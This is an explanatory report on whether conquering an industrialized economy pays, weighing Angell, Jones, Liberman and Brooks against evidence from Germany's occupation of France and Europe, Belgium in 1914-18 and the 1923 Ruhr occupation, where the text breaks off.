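# Does conquering an industrialized economy pay?

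## What does it mean to say that conquest pays?

Conquest is the seizure of another country's territory by force. Through most of recorded history, rulers expected to profit from it. They gained farmland, stores of grain, precious metals and subjects they could tax. Economists and scholars of international relations have disputed for more than a century whether a conqueror can still profit from seizing an industrialized economy, with its factories, railways, banks and skilled workers.

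In *The Great Illusion* (1909), Norman Angell argued that one modern nation cannot enrich itself by subjugating another, because modern wealth rests on credit and contracts that confiscation would destroy. Peter Liberman studied five twentieth-century occupations in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) and concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate. Stephen Brooks, in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999), agreed that popular resistance need not ruin a conqueror, but argued that companies now organize production across borders in ways that lower the gains from seizing the most advanced countries. These conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because "pay" can mean several things and the three writers did not all measure the same one.

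### Two senses of the word

J. H. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, noticed the ambiguity in Angell's claim that conquest is economically futile. The claim may mean that the victor gains something, but less than the war and the preparations for it cost. Or it may mean that the victor gains nothing, so that "nothing appears on the credit side of the balance-sheet."

Jones thought it obvious that war costs more than it brings in, at least over any period a government could sensibly plan for. He counted among the costs both armaments and the defense of new territory against other enemies. But he rejected Angell's claim that a conqueror can gain nothing. Angell had written that if Britain conquered Germany, it could not "make a single Briton a shilling's worth the richer."

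Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other. A war can bankrupt the victor even if the occupied factories deliver goods, and a list of captured coal and machinery does not prove that the war was worth fighting. Jones also wanted to keep both claims apart from the question of whether a conquest can succeed. He noticed that Angell, writing about Canada, argued that Germany could not conquer it, that it would not obey if conquered, and that Germany would gain nothing even if it did obey. Only the last of these arguments is about profit. Jones reasoned that to discuss what conquest yields, one has to suppose that the conqueror has won and can impose his will. He still regarded war as immoral, whatever it earned.

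Earlier critics of empire had mostly objected to its cost. Adam Smith estimated in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that two wars fought on behalf of the colonies had cost Britain more than twice its entire national debt before the first of them. He thought territories that supplied neither revenue nor soldiers were a "splendid and showy equipage" rather than real provinces. This objection left open whether a territory that did supply them would be worth holding. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, urged revolutionary France in 1793 to give up its colonies on similar grounds. According to *Richard Cobden and British Imperialism* (2015), Cobden, the nineteenth-century free-trade campaigner, objected to both the expense of colonial government and the instability caused by imperial ambitions.

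Balance-of-power strategists assumed the opposite. Leo Amery, a British journalist who later became a cabinet minister, said in 1904 that success would go to the powers with "the greatest industrial base." He was responding to a lecture by the geographer Halford Mackinder, and Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* mistakenly credits the remark to Mackinder. If Amery was right, an industrial region is worth seizing, and worth fighting to keep out of a rival's hands. Angell's book challenged this way of thinking, and it went further than Smith or Cobden had needed to.

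### What goes into the account

This report uses two totals to distinguish Jones's two senses. The *yield* is what a conqueror takes from a captured economy, minus the cost of controlling and administering it. Most of that cost is *control costs*, the spending on troops, police and officials needed to keep a captured population obedient. The *full balance* is the yield plus any strategic gain, minus everything else the conquest costs, such as the war itself, sanctions and retaliation by other states. Angell's strong claim is that the yield is zero or negative, while the older and milder claim is that the full balance is negative.

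Liberman studied what a captured economy delivers to its conqueror. He left out two costs, the fighting and economic sanctions by states outside the empire. He also left out two benefits, the removal of neighbors who might have become hostile and the use of strategically placed territory, such as ground for military bases. Brooks, who adopts the same definition, explains why. All four belong to the costs of war or to strategy and do not change what the captured economy delivers. Other scholars had already studied them at length. Including them would also leave little to explain, because Liberman himself accepts that conquest usually does not pay after counting the cost of seizing territory and the response of rival states.

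The boundary is hard to apply. The Soviet Union kept a large army in Eastern Europe during the Cold War, partly to face the Western alliance and partly, perhaps, to keep the local population in order. Only spending for the second purpose counts as a control cost. Brooks points out that nobody can confidently divide the expense between the two, and the division can determine whether the occupation counts as profitable.

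Two percentages let us compare occupations of different sizes. The *extraction rate* is the yield as a percentage of what the captured economy could produce. *Cumulativity* is how much a captured economy adds to the conqueror's strength, as a percentage of what an equal home province would add. Van Evera uses the word more broadly, for any resource whose possession helps a state protect or acquire other resources, and he stresses that the figure can be negative. A territory that takes more resources to police and administer than it supplies is a "millstone." His term "transfer discount" refers to the difference between a resource's value to its original owner and its value to a conqueror.

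### An invented example

Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods a year, of which its government can mobilize 50. The country conquers a neighbor whose economy could produce 60. Under occupation, some workers slow down, some flee and some materials no longer arrive, so the neighbor's output falls to 48. The conqueror takes 20 and spends 2 on keeping control.

| Item | Per year | Calculation |
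|---|---|---|
| Home output | 100 | |
| Home mobilization | 50 | 50 percent of home output |
| Potential output of the captured economy | 60 | |
| Actual output under occupation | 48 | |
| Goods the conqueror takes | 20 | |
| Control costs | 2 | |
| Yield | 18 | 20 − 2 |
| Extraction rate | 30 percent | 18 ÷ 60 |
| Cumulativity | 60 percent | 30 percent ÷ 50 percent |

The extraction rate is the amount extracted divided by potential output, which is 60 here, rather than the actual output of 48. Using actual output would make conquerors look more efficient when they damage the economy, since 18 is 37.5 percent of 48 but 30 percent of 60. Historical studies usually have to use prewar output as an estimate of potential output.

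Cumulativity is 60 percent because a home province of the same size would have supplied 30 (half of 60), and the captured one supplies 18. The 12-unit shortfall has three sources. The fall in output accounts for 6, since half of 48 is only 24. The conqueror then takes 20 where a home government would have raised 24, which loses another 4, and control costs absorb the last 2. Control is the smallest of the three losses in this case. A conqueror can lose more from idle machines than from the cost of policing, although much of the debate has been about resistance and repression.

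The invented figures are close to real ones. Van Evera, drawing on Liberman's data, gives an average net extraction of 33 percent of prewar output for Nazi Germany's main conquests in western and central Europe, while Germany and Britain mobilized about 50 percent at home. That implies a cumulativity of roughly two thirds. Liberman's own rule of thumb is more cautious, as he reckons that an unwilling vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

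The full balance also includes the cost of the war. If the conqueror holds the territory for four years, the yield comes to 72, so a war that cost 100 leaves a loss of 28, before counting any sanctions or retaliation. In Jones's two senses, then, the occupation paid but the conquest did not. The result also depends heavily on how long the conqueror holds the territory. By the end of a sixth year the yield would have reached 108, enough to cover the cost of the war, ignoring interest. Jones allowed that even an expensive war might come out ahead over a century, provided that the annual gain exceeded the interest on its cost, but he thought no government was entitled to gamble on anything so remote.

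### Why the yield matters by itself

Liberman's measure of profit leaves out the war itself. In Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), Alex Danchev, a professor of international relations, objected that Liberman defines profit "too narrowly" and that conquest does not pay on a wider historical view. Liberman's own work offers support for this objection. Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the war against Germany. Hitler's conquests added to German strength but provoked a coalition that was stronger still. Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia led to a clash with the far larger American economy, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe produced NATO and a costly arms race.

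This is hard to dispute as a verdict on whether those governments were wise to attack. But it also shows that conquest was unprofitable in each case because other states opposed it. Brooks concludes from Liberman's approach that a higher yield gives an expansionist state more reason to upset the existing order. He also concludes that if the yield is positive, peace depends on the factors Liberman left out: military deterrence, the willingness of other states to combine against an aggressor, and the destructiveness of modern war.

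In the invented example, if the yield is zero, no war is worth fighting for economic gain, however little it costs, and defenders can worry a little less. If the yield is 18 a year, the conqueror collects 72 over four years. A war that costs 100 then loses money, but a quick surrender that costs the attacker only 40 leaves a profit of 32. Defenders therefore have to keep the expected cost of victory above 72, year after year, and convince the other side that they have done so.

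Van Evera emphasizes a further danger of a high yield. The conqueror in the example can now mobilize 68 units instead of 50, and can use the additional 18 in the next war. When one conquest makes the next easier, states have reason to fight hard to prevent even small losses, because each struggle affects the outcome of later ones.

Even if the full balance is positive, conquest may not be a government's best choice, since the same soldiers and money might have earned more at home. *Crude Calculations* (2021) tries to explain why powerful countries no longer conquer states whose wealth would be easy to extract. It focuses on the would-be conqueror's own productivity, which raises the opportunity cost of conquest.

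### Whose gain?

Whether conquest pays also depends on whose gains are counted. Angell considered gains to individual citizens. He wrote that no individual German obtained a mark's worth of Alsatian property when Germany annexed Alsace in 1871, and that Londoners would be no richer if the City of London annexed the county of Hertford. Liberman asks what the conquering state can extract and use for its own purposes. These measures can easily diverge. If the government in the example spends its 18 units on tanks, its own resources have risen by more than a third while its citizens consume the same as before. A finding that citizens gained nothing from an annexation therefore does not refute a finding that an occupier's war economy gained a great deal.

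Conquest can also benefit the conqueror while making the world as a whole poorer. Jones imagined that Germany had defeated Britain and forced it to admit German goods duty-free while taxing everyone else's. Germany might gain ten shillings while the world as a whole lost twenty, and a German government might still prefer this wasteful arrangement.

Brooks is concerned with relative power, and says explicitly that he is not measuring the welfare of consumers and firms, which liberal writers on trade usually measure. Relative power depends on what rivals have as well as on what the conqueror takes. Suppose that a third country, which stayed out of the war, can mobilize 60 units. The conqueror could mobilize 50 units before the conquest and can mobilize 68 afterward, so it goes from weaker than the third country to stronger, entirely because of the yield. The conquest also removes the defeated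 neighbor's strength. If that neighbor could mobilize half of its 60 units for its own defense, the conqueror faces 30 fewer units of opposing strength, even if the occupation delivers nothing. Van Evera notes that conquerors can gain in this way purely by weakening an enemy. In Liberman's accounting this gain is a strategic benefit, so it counts toward the full balance but not the yield.

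## How much did Germany take from occupied Europe, and how?

Germany's occupation of France from 1940 to 1944 is hard to reconcile with Angell's strong claim that a modern economy yields its conqueror nothing. France had the second-largest economy on the European continent, and its army collapsed in six weeks. After the armistice of June 22, 1940, Germany took three eastern departments for itself, ran two northern ones from Belgium, and occupied the north and west of what remained. A French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain, based in Vichy, kept the southeast until German troops occupied it too in November 1942. Vichy set economic policy for both zones, subject to German approval in the occupied one, so French officials organized most of the transfer to Germany.

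### Buying French goods with French money

Germany began by looting. Eugene White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* (2016) cites the historian Alan Milward's estimate that German forces seized goods worth 154 billion francs in 1938 prices, about a third of it military equipment. Most of the looting happened in 1940, with the encouragement of Hermann Göring, who ran Germany's economic program for rearmament.

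An army can loot existing goods, such as locomotives, only once, so to keep goods coming, Germany had to leave the factories running and pay their owners. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how Germany did this at French expense.

A week before the attack, Germany set up a credit office to issue notes that its troops could spend in the countries they overran. Nobody could spend these notes in Germany or exchange them for ordinary Reichsmarks, so any inflation they caused stayed abroad. When the notes reached the Banque de France, the French central bank, it had to redeem them in francs and charge the French state. White puts the total at 50 billion francs.

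On May 20, 1940, Germany fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, and later applied the same rate to trade. Milward calculated that this overvalued the mark by 50 percent based on the dollar exchange rates of June 1940, and by slightly more based on prewar sterling rates. By the dollar measure, a mark was really worth a little over 13 francs, so a lathe priced at 2,000 francs cost a German buyer 100 marks instead of 150.

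The occupation costs, nominally for the upkeep of German troops in France, were much larger. Germany demanded 20 million marks a day, or 400 million francs at 20 francs to the mark. The exchange rate also increased this charge, since at 13.3 francs to the mark it would have been about 267 million francs. French negotiators protested that the Germans could buy the whole country with the money. Hans Hemmen, who led the German economic delegation, agreed that the charge was very heavy and reminded them of the reparations Germany had faced after the First World War.

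At 400 million francs a day, the bill came to 146 billion francs a year. French gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced, was 433 billion francs in 1939. Germany was demanding about a third of prewar output each year, far more than the occupation cost. At first the German authorities could not spend all of the money.

The Germans held the money in an account at the Banque de France, which created francs to fill it. If the German army wanted trucks, it ordered them from a French manufacturer and paid from this account. The manufacturer received the full price and perhaps made a profit. Germany got the trucks, and France was left with more francs and fewer goods to spend them on. Pierre Arnoult, a senior French finance official, later wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us."

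Germany adjusted the daily charge on France as its fortunes in the war changed. It cut the charge to 300 million francs in May 1941, when unspent francs were piling up and the French were offering shares in Polish and Balkan companies in exchange for relief. After the attack on the Soviet Union failed to bring a quick victory, Germany rapidly used up the unspent francs, and in December 1942 it raised the charge to 500 million.

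Payments for French exports to Germany went through a clearing account. Each country paid its own exporters in its own currency, and the two governments offset the value of one country's exports against the other's, so that only an imbalance in trade left a debt. Germany bought far more from France than it sold there, and the French central bank covered the difference by creating francs to pay the exporters. By the end of 1943 Germany owed France 118.8 billion francs on this account. Pierre Cathala, Vichy's finance minister, still maintained that December that Germany would one day repay it.

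German plans for this purchasing power changed during the occupation. The Nazis at first planned to turn France back into a mainly agricultural country, which suited Pétain's nostalgia for rural life. The German foreign office wanted French industry to work for the war instead, and the first winter in Russia settled the argument in its favor. Germany came to order everything from small arms to aircraft. According to Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War* (2016), France delivered between a third and a half of its industrial output to Germany, and by 1943 half of French workers were working for the German war effort.

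### How Vichy raised the money

Creating hundreds of billions of francs while goods left the country would normally raise prices sharply. Vichy's ministers would do almost anything to prevent this. They remembered the inflation of the 1920s, feared ruining the bondholders who supported them, and expected France to need a sound currency in a Europe that Germany would dominate.

Their answer was the *politique de circuit*, or policy of closing the circuit. The central bank created francs for the Germans, who spent them in France. The treasury then tried to get the money back by selling bonds to the French companies and workers who had received it, and used the proceeds to repay the central bank. If people put all the extra money into bonds, it could not push up prices. In effect, French savers would give up goods now in return for their own government's promise to pay them later.

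The government left savers few alternatives to funding the state. Rationing and price controls meant people had money they could not legally spend, and much of it went into banks, which were under pressure to lend it to the state. Short-term government bonds made up about a third of the banks' portfolios in 1938 and 90 percent by the end of 1943. Investors who hoped to escape inflation by buying shares faced a tax on their gains, a cap on dividends and a daily limit on price rises. When share prices rose anyway, the German authorities sold shares that had belonged to Jews to drive prices down.

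Money still left the circuit, mainly for the black market. By 1944 official prices had risen by about 150 percent and wages by only 60 percent, so an average wage bought roughly 36 percent less than before, even for someone who could find everything at the official price.

Over the whole period, taxes supplied 30 percent of the money, borrowing 36 percent and money creation 34 percent. White gives these as shares of the payments to Germany, but the 2006 paper sets the yearly figures beside total state spending. They are more plausibly shares of total spending, since Occhino and colleagues also say that taxes roughly covered Vichy's ordinary expenditure. In 1943, for example, taxes at 30 percent of total spending would have raised about 122 billion francs, less than the 135 billion of ordinary spending, leaving nothing for Germany. On this reading, Vichy paid essentially the whole German bill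 by borrowing and creating money.

Taxes did become a heavier burden, though. Revenue hardly changed in real terms, but the economy shrank, so taxes rose from 14 percent of GDP before the war to 25 percent in 1943.

Borrowing also left open who would eventually pay. French public debt rose from 98 percent of GDP in 1939 to 216 percent in 1944. After the liberation, retail prices rose by about half every year from 1945 to 1948, and White calculates that this inflation alone brought the debt down to 102 percent of GDP. Savers who had bought Vichy's bonds got back francs worth a fraction of what they had lent, and so paid for some of what the Germans had bought.

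### The size of the French payments

The yearly figures from Occhino and colleagues include the clearing credits but leave out the loot:

| Year | French GDP (billion francs) | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Payments as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 419 | 81.6 | 19.5 percent |
| 1941 | 392 | 144.3 | 36.8 percent |
| 1942 | 424 | 156.7 | 36.9 percent |
| 1943 | 493 | 273.6 | 55.5 percent |
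| 1944 | 739 | 206.3 | 27.9 percent |

The payments were a lower share of French output in 1940 and 1944 because Germany controlled France for only part of those years. The share peaked at 55.5 percent in 1943 both because Germany demanded more and because the French economy had shrunk, so the peak exaggerates how much more Germany was getting. Comparing the payments with prewar output gives a better measure of the yield. Adjusted for inflation, they total 479 billion francs, or 111 percent of GDP in 1939. White reaches 147 percent by adding the loot.

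The occupation lasted a little over four years, so Germany took about 27 percent of prewar output a year, or 35 percent including loot. This is nearly the extraction rate, but without control costs subtracted. It fits Van Evera's average of 33 percent for Germany's main conquests. Liberman found that France supplied about half of what Germany took from Western Europe, although the rates were higher in the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway.

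There are two reasons to think the French figures are too high. Official GDP excludes the black market, which may have reached 15 to 20 percent of GDP. If unrecorded production added a fifth to output in 1943, that year's payments fall from 55.5 percent of GDP to about 46 percent. Occhino and colleagues also had to adjust for inflation using official retail prices, which probably understate it and so overstate the later payments in 1939 francs. But the figures are too low in one respect, because they leave out the labor of French prisoners and conscripts in Germany. None of these corrections is nearly large enough to support the claim that the conqueror gained nothing.

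A comparison with earlier reparations gives a sense of scale. The last column supposes that the paying country borrowed the entire sum abroad and then serviced the loan, which is the least painful way to meet a large one-time bill:

| Payment | Total as a share of one year's GDP | Yearly cost if borrowed abroad, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| France after 1815 | 18–21 percent | 1.2–1.4 percent |
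| France after 1871 | 25 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Germany after the First World War | 83 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Vichy France, 1940–1944 | 111 percent | 2.6 percent |

Vichy's burden was heavier relative to Germany's reparations than the last column suggests, where it looks hardly worse. Germany borrowed more abroad than it ever repaid and then defaulted on its reparations, whereas France handed over the resources and had no access to foreign lenders. Occhino and colleagues used a model of the French economy to estimate the effect of the payments under Vichy's actual policies, and found that they required a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years. The true loss was probably larger, because the model assumes an economy that works smoothly apart from the government's own interventions. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), the published version of the study,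 describes its estimates as a lower bound.

### Taking the workers

Germany also took people. It had captured about two million French soldiers in 1940 and still held 952,000 of them in September 1941, many of them working on German farms and in factories. As the army called up more Germans, the German civilian workforce fell from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944, and Germany became desperate for foreign labor.

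Fritz Sauckel, whom Hitler put in charge of recruiting labor, wanted 150,000 skilled French workers at once. In June 1942 Pierre Laval, Pétain's chief minister, proposed an exchange in which Germany would release one prisoner of war for every three workers who volunteered. Too few volunteered, so in September Vichy made men aged 18 to 50 and many unmarried women liable for labor service. In February 1943 it conscripted all men born between 1920 and 1922 for two years. By the autumn of 1943 there were 1.39 million French prisoners and civilian workers in Germany, about a tenth of the French labor force.

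These workers were useful to Germany. Wartime German surveys rated French workers at 80 to 100 percent of German productivity, although racial prejudice may have biased the results. But removing them damaged the occupied economy, which was supplying Germany with goods. Hein Klemann, in Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), estimates that for every young man taken from Western Europe, two more went into hiding. If all three had been working, the occupied economy lost three workers for each one Germany gained. Many of those in hiding joined the resistance.

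Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, saw the problem and fought Sauckel over it. He wanted French workers to stay in France and produce for Germany there, so he designated certain French factories whose employees Sauckel could not conscript. The number of French civilians working in Germany then leveled off at around 650,000.

### Why output fell

Germany was taking a growing share of a shrinking French economy. Milward estimated that French output fell by about a third between 1938 and 1943. More recent figures show a fall of 25 percent by 1943 and 47 percent by 1944. These figures all leave out the black market, so the real decline was smaller, though White still regards it as enormous. At the liberation, industrial production was 40 percent of its prewar level.

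This was partly because fewer people were at work. France had 16.4 million people in productive employment in 1938. Lost territory, deaths in the fighting and the capture of soldiers cut this by 14 percent, to 14.1 million, before Germany had conscripted any civilians.

Klemann puts more weight on coal and raw materials. Germany was short of these itself, and Nazi leaders could not see the advantage of sending them to factories in occupied countries, even those filling German orders. French plants then stood idle for lack of fuel, and their deliveries fell short. Klemann says sabotage was not the cause. Liberman likewise attributes the economic decline across Western Europe to shortages of raw materials rather than to active or passive resistance.

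Germany lost a great deal in France, mostly because of the blockade, its own allocation of coal and its demand for workers. Many scholars had instead expected conquerors to lose through popular resistance. A conqueror with secure access to raw materials might have done better than Germany did.

German orders helped bring Western Europe to full employment in 1941 for the first time since 1929, and the region boomed until coal and materials ran short that autumn. Companies made profits and invested them. Klemann finds that Dutch industrial capacity was substantially higher in 1945 than in 1940. Legal economic activity in the Netherlands fell by about a quarter, but the drop was 14 percent after a modest allowance for clandestine production.

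Clandestine production softened the decline, but its output was lost to the occupier. In the Netherlands it made up 20 to 25 percent of agricultural output, and a farmer who secretly sold butter to neighbors kept it from the Germans. Scherner and White take this production as a sign that German control had limits, but judge that it did not greatly hamper the occupiers. Because of it, people in the occupied countries also lived somewhat better than their official rations suggest.

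### What control cost

The German authorities had neither the staff nor the money to govern Western Europe directly. The European Holocaust Research Infrastructure's *General Introduction Part II* explains that they set up supervisory administrations in France, Belgium and the Netherlands and left day-to-day matters to local officials wherever they could. French tax collectors raised the taxes, French bankers placed the bonds, and French police helped round up Jews. White says that Germany therefore needed few troops to control France.

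The occupation payments help show that control was cheap. They were supposed to cover the upkeep of the occupying forces, but they exceeded it by so much that Germany could spend much of the money on weapons and civilian goods. Marcel Boldorf and Jonas Scherner, whose research Scherner and White summarize, found that a considerable share went toward the war on the eastern front. Many of the German soldiers in France were also guarding the coast against Britain and the United States, not keeping the French in order. Germany would have had to feed and pay these men somewhere, so the French money spent on them counts as yield, not as a cost of control.

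Brooks warns against generalizing from France. Conquerors tend to avoid countries that would resist fiercely, and fail to subdue some of those they attack, so the occupations we can study are disproportionately easy ones. Whatever made France quick to surrender in 1940 probably also made it easier to govern afterward. Brooks suspects that a conquered Britain would have been much harder to exploit. This is a fair objection to treating the French extraction rate as typical, but it does not affect the evidence for how much Germany took from France.

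### Occupied Europe as a whole

Estimates for the whole of occupied Europe can look further apart than they are because they compare Germany's gains with different totals. Milward estimated that Germany's wartime revenue from the occupied countries equaled 40 percent of its own tax revenue, and that France provided 42 percent of this occupation revenue. Scherner and White conclude that foreign funds covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. Their figure is lower largely because the war cost much more than German taxes brought in, and Germany borrowed to cover the gap.

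Klemann's total falls in the middle of that range. He counts 93.6 billion marks in contributions up to the end of 1944, and 118.2 billion after adding unpaid booty and forced labor. The larger total is 28.6 percent of the cost of the German war effort. John Gillingham's *The Politics of Business in the Economic Grossraum* gives a compatible figure of 80.1 billion marks by March 1944. The historian Götz Aly has argued that the occupied countries paid for 70 percent of the war. Klemann gives that estimate little credence. On his figures, 70 percent would be about 290 billion marks, more than twice his larger total.

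His numbers also agree well with Milward's on the French share. He puts France's contribution at 955 marks per person, or about 40 billion marks for a population of 42 million, which is 43 percent of the 93.6 billion.

Even so, Klemann considers German exploitation a failure. The occupied economies were together about twice the size of Germany's (those of Western Europe alone were 86 percent as large), yet they paid for less than 30 percent of the war. The Dutch contributed 1,667 marks per person and the Norwegians 2,379. If Germany had extracted as much per person from France as from the Netherlands, it would have gained another 30 billion marks. But these figures show only that cumulativity was well below 100 percent. The yield was still large, and White finds it hard to imagine Germany supplying a two-front war without it.

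Any total in marks needs some caution. The official exchange rate undervalued French goods in 1940, so the early deliveries were worth more than the accounts show. French prices then rose while the rate stayed fixed, which raised the recorded value of the same goods in marks.

How much Germany took also depended on political choices and on what it wanted from each country. Denmark was as easy to reach as the Netherlands and had a productive economy, but it delivered only about a tenth of its output to Germany, while France and the Netherlands delivered a third to a half of their industrial output. Scherner and White attribute such gaps among the richer countries to politics.

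### The poorer and more brutal east

In the occupied parts of the Soviet Union, Poland and the Baltic states, Germany relied on terror far more than on local officials. The Nazis considered Slavs inferior and targeted Jews and Roma for murder. Armies also fought back and forth across the region for years, living off the land as they advanced and destroying what they could not carry when they retreated.

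The region had half of the population of occupied Europe but supplied a tenth of the contributions, or 9.3 billion marks. That was about 90 marks per person, compared with 1,170 in Western Europe. Poverty explains only some of the difference, because income per person before the war was a little under half the western level, while the contribution per person was one-thirteenth of the western level.

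These figures leave out unpaid booty and forced labor. Germany took a great deal of both from the east, conscripting many more workers from Poland and the Soviet Union than from France. But even if all the booty and forced labor that Klemann adds for the whole of Europe had come from the east, the eastern total would be only about 330 marks per person, less than a third of the western figure. German policy in the east destroyed much of what a conqueror might have used. Germany gained most where it left an industrial economy more or less intact and had local people run it, and extreme violence did not by itself produce a high yield.

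The occupations caused hunger and forced labor as well as financial losses. In France the official adult ration fell from 2,500 calories a day in 1939 to as little as 1,200. Those who could not afford the black market went hungry, and mortality rose. By the end of the war, the meat ration was 18 percent of prewar consumption and the fat ration was 31 percent. The Netherlands suffered a famine in 1944. Forced laborers from Eastern Europe lived in barracks in Germany, wore markings that set them apart, and worked longer hours than Germans for less pay and less food.

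Klemann counts about 32 million deaths in occupied Europe, a tenth of its prewar population. The dead include 4.9 million murdered Jews, 214,000 of them from Western Europe. Another 15.3 million were non-Jewish civilians, and he attributes most of their deaths to hardships caused by the occupation. In the east, where the Germans denied food rations to people they considered unproductive, one person in seven died.

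## Why did occupied populations keep producing?

Few people in occupied Western Europe wanted the Germans there, but most people kept working, and much of what they produced went to Germany. Many international relations scholars believed that nationalism had made this kind of exploitation impossible in advanced countries. Brooks cites Klaus Knorr (1975), Robert Gilpin (1981) and Richard Rosecrance (1986) as examples. Liberman called their position the *quagmire view*.

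On this view, uprisings force a conqueror to spend more on troops and police, while strikes, sabotage and slow work leave him less to take. In the invented example from the first section, the conqueror took 20 units a year and spent 2 on control, for a yield of 18. If resistance cut what he could take to 10 and raised control costs to 8, the yield would fall to 2.

Liberman argued that people who hate an occupier will not act on their hatred if the occupier is ruthless enough, whereas the quagmire view assumes that they will.

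### Why hostile people may not resist

Suppose all 1,000 workers in an occupied steelworks want to deny the occupier steel. A strike by all of them would stop production, but a single worker who stays home barely reduces it, loses his pay and may be arrested. He will also benefit from liberation whether or not he helped bring it about. Each worker therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and the plant can keep running even though every worker wants it to stop. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem.

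Organizations help people resist together. A union can call the whole workforce out on strike on the same morning and support the strikers' families, and people can learn from an underground newspaper that others are ready to act. An occupier who arrests union leaders, closes newspapers and punishes whole neighborhoods for one person's sabotage makes resistance harder to organize and more dangerous to join. According to Brooks, Liberman's main claim is that popular resistance falls as the conqueror becomes more ruthless.

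This explains why strikes were rare better than it explains why people worked reasonably hard. A lathe operator can waste ten minutes of every hour without anyone else's cooperation, and supervisors may not notice, especially if the work is skilled. An occupier therefore also needs people to have their own reasons to work.

Hunger is one reason occupied populations kept producing. A farmer can eat what he grows and hide part of the harvest, but a city worker has to buy food with wages and ration coupons. Liberman argued that when an economy moves away from agriculture, a conqueror can use "work or starve" tactics on most of the population.

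Employers and officials have more to lose than their wages. A factory owner who refuses German orders may have his machines shipped away and his workers deported, or be replaced by a German manager. Officials who resign may be replaced by people more willing to please the occupier. In the Second World War, Société Générale de Belgique, the dominant Belgian holding company, entered into what Gillingham calls "a kind of mutual defense pact" with Deutsche Bank. Heavy industry in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, found Belgian firms a place in German production programs, which brought the firms orders and gave Germany their output. Gillingham considers both the bank and Ruhr industry a moderating influence on the occupation, which gave Belgian firms some protection.

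Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, uses similar reasoning to explain why some states win a war and then fail as occupiers. He treats the occupier as an employer who needs the local elite to carry out his wishes, and asks what that elite would lose by obeying. He contrasts the American failure in Iraq from 2003 to 2008 with the Allied success in France from 1815 to 1818. He studies political goals rather than output, but his model suggests that brutality alone might not be enough, because local leaders will not cooperate if they would lose more by cooperating than by refusing.

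Liberman went further and argued that economic development makes a country more profitable to conquer, partly because people in a rich country need a smaller share of what they produce to live on. Suppose a person needs 80 units of goods a year to stay fit for work. In a poor country where each person produces 100, a conqueror can take at most 20. In a rich country where each produces 400, he can take up to 320, which is sixteen times as much from four times the output.

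If control costs 5 units per person in the poor country and four times as much in the rich one, the conqueror is left with 15 units per person in the first and 300 in the second. Control would have to cost 305 units per person in the rich country, about sixty times as much as in the poor one, to make the two equally profitable. No real occupier can push a whole population down to subsistence without losing output, so these figures are upper limits. They still show why a modest rise in resistance need not cancel out the gains from seizing a richer country.

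West Europeans' four years of compliance under German occupation are weak evidence of how they would have behaved over decades. For much of that time they could hope for an Allied landing, and resistance had already grown once Germany began conscripting workers. Liberman, quoted in Danchev's Times Higher Education review, goes further than this evidence allows when he infers that West Europeans seemed "willing to collaborate indefinitely" and might still have been working for the Nazis in the 1990s if the German army had stayed loyal and the Allies had not come.

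### Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914–1918

According to Brooks, Liberman found that Germany gained little from occupying almost all of Belgium during the First World War because it was not ruthless enough.

The German army killed more than 5,000 Belgian civilians during the invasion, but Germany did not use hunger to make Belgians work. The Commission for Relief in Belgium, which the American engineer Herbert Hoover organized in 1914, shipped in food under guarantees from both sides, so a Belgian railwayman or miner who refused to work for the Germans could still eat. The arrangement spared Germany the expense of feeding the country, and ending it would have antagonized the United States, which was then neutral.

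Germany began deporting Belgian workers for forced labor in the autumn of 1916. It took roughly 120,000, some to Germany and others to work behind the front. Neutral governments protested, many of the deportees worked badly or refused to work, and Germany stopped deporting Belgians to its own factories early in 1917. The episode fits Danchev's summary of Liberman, that invaders fail when moral, international or economic constraints keep them from using coercion, and in Belgium the constraint was mostly international.

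Luxembourg was easier to exploit. Its government stayed in office, and the country had long belonged to the German customs union, so its steelworks could supply Germany much as they had before the war. When miners and steelworkers struck in 1917, German troops broke the strike.

### The Ruhr, 1923–1924

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to pay reparations, partly in coal, and Germany regularly delivered less than it owed. According to Sally Marks's *The Myths of Reparations* (1978), Germany owed 53.2 million tons of coal between January 1920 and January 1922 and delivered 37.6 million. On January 9, 1923, the Allied reparations commission declared another default. Two days later, French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr with engineers sent to obtain the coal.

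General Jean Degoutte, the French commander in the Ruhr, created the Inter-Allied Mission for the Control of Factories and Mines (MICUM) to keep coal and coke moving (German History in Documents and Images). Its arrival had the opposite effect, as workers went on strike and the German government adopted passive resistance as official policy. Berlin banned coal deliveries to the occupiers and forbade its officials to obey their orders (Ronchini 2024, *French & Belgian Occupation of the Ruhr*).

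The Ruhr met Liberman's conditions for resistance. Conan Fischer's *Ruhr Occupation* (1914-1918-online, 2016) traces the campaign to the region's organized labor movement, from which it spread to public officials and business. Strikers also had an income, because the German government subsidized companies, owners and workers in the Ruhr while its industry came to a halt (German History in Documents and Images). The subsidies let miners stay home without going hungry, at least until the money became worthless.

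The occupiers responded by imposing martial law, sealing the border between the Ruhr and the rest of Germany, and sending in their own engineers to run the railways. Ronchini estimates that they expelled about 16,000 civil servants and deported 120,000 to 150,000 people in total from the Ruhr and the nearby Rhineland. A few right-wing paramilitaries turned to sabotage, and military courts usually imposed the death sentence on those who were caught.

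For the first few months of the Ruhr occupation, France got less coal than it would have received without invading. According to French official figures quoted by a *Daily Mail* correspondent in March 1923 (archived in New Zealand's Papers Past), France had received 225,000 tons of fuel from the Ruhr, whereas France and Belgium together would have received a million tons without the occupation. The operation had already cost France 100 million francs.

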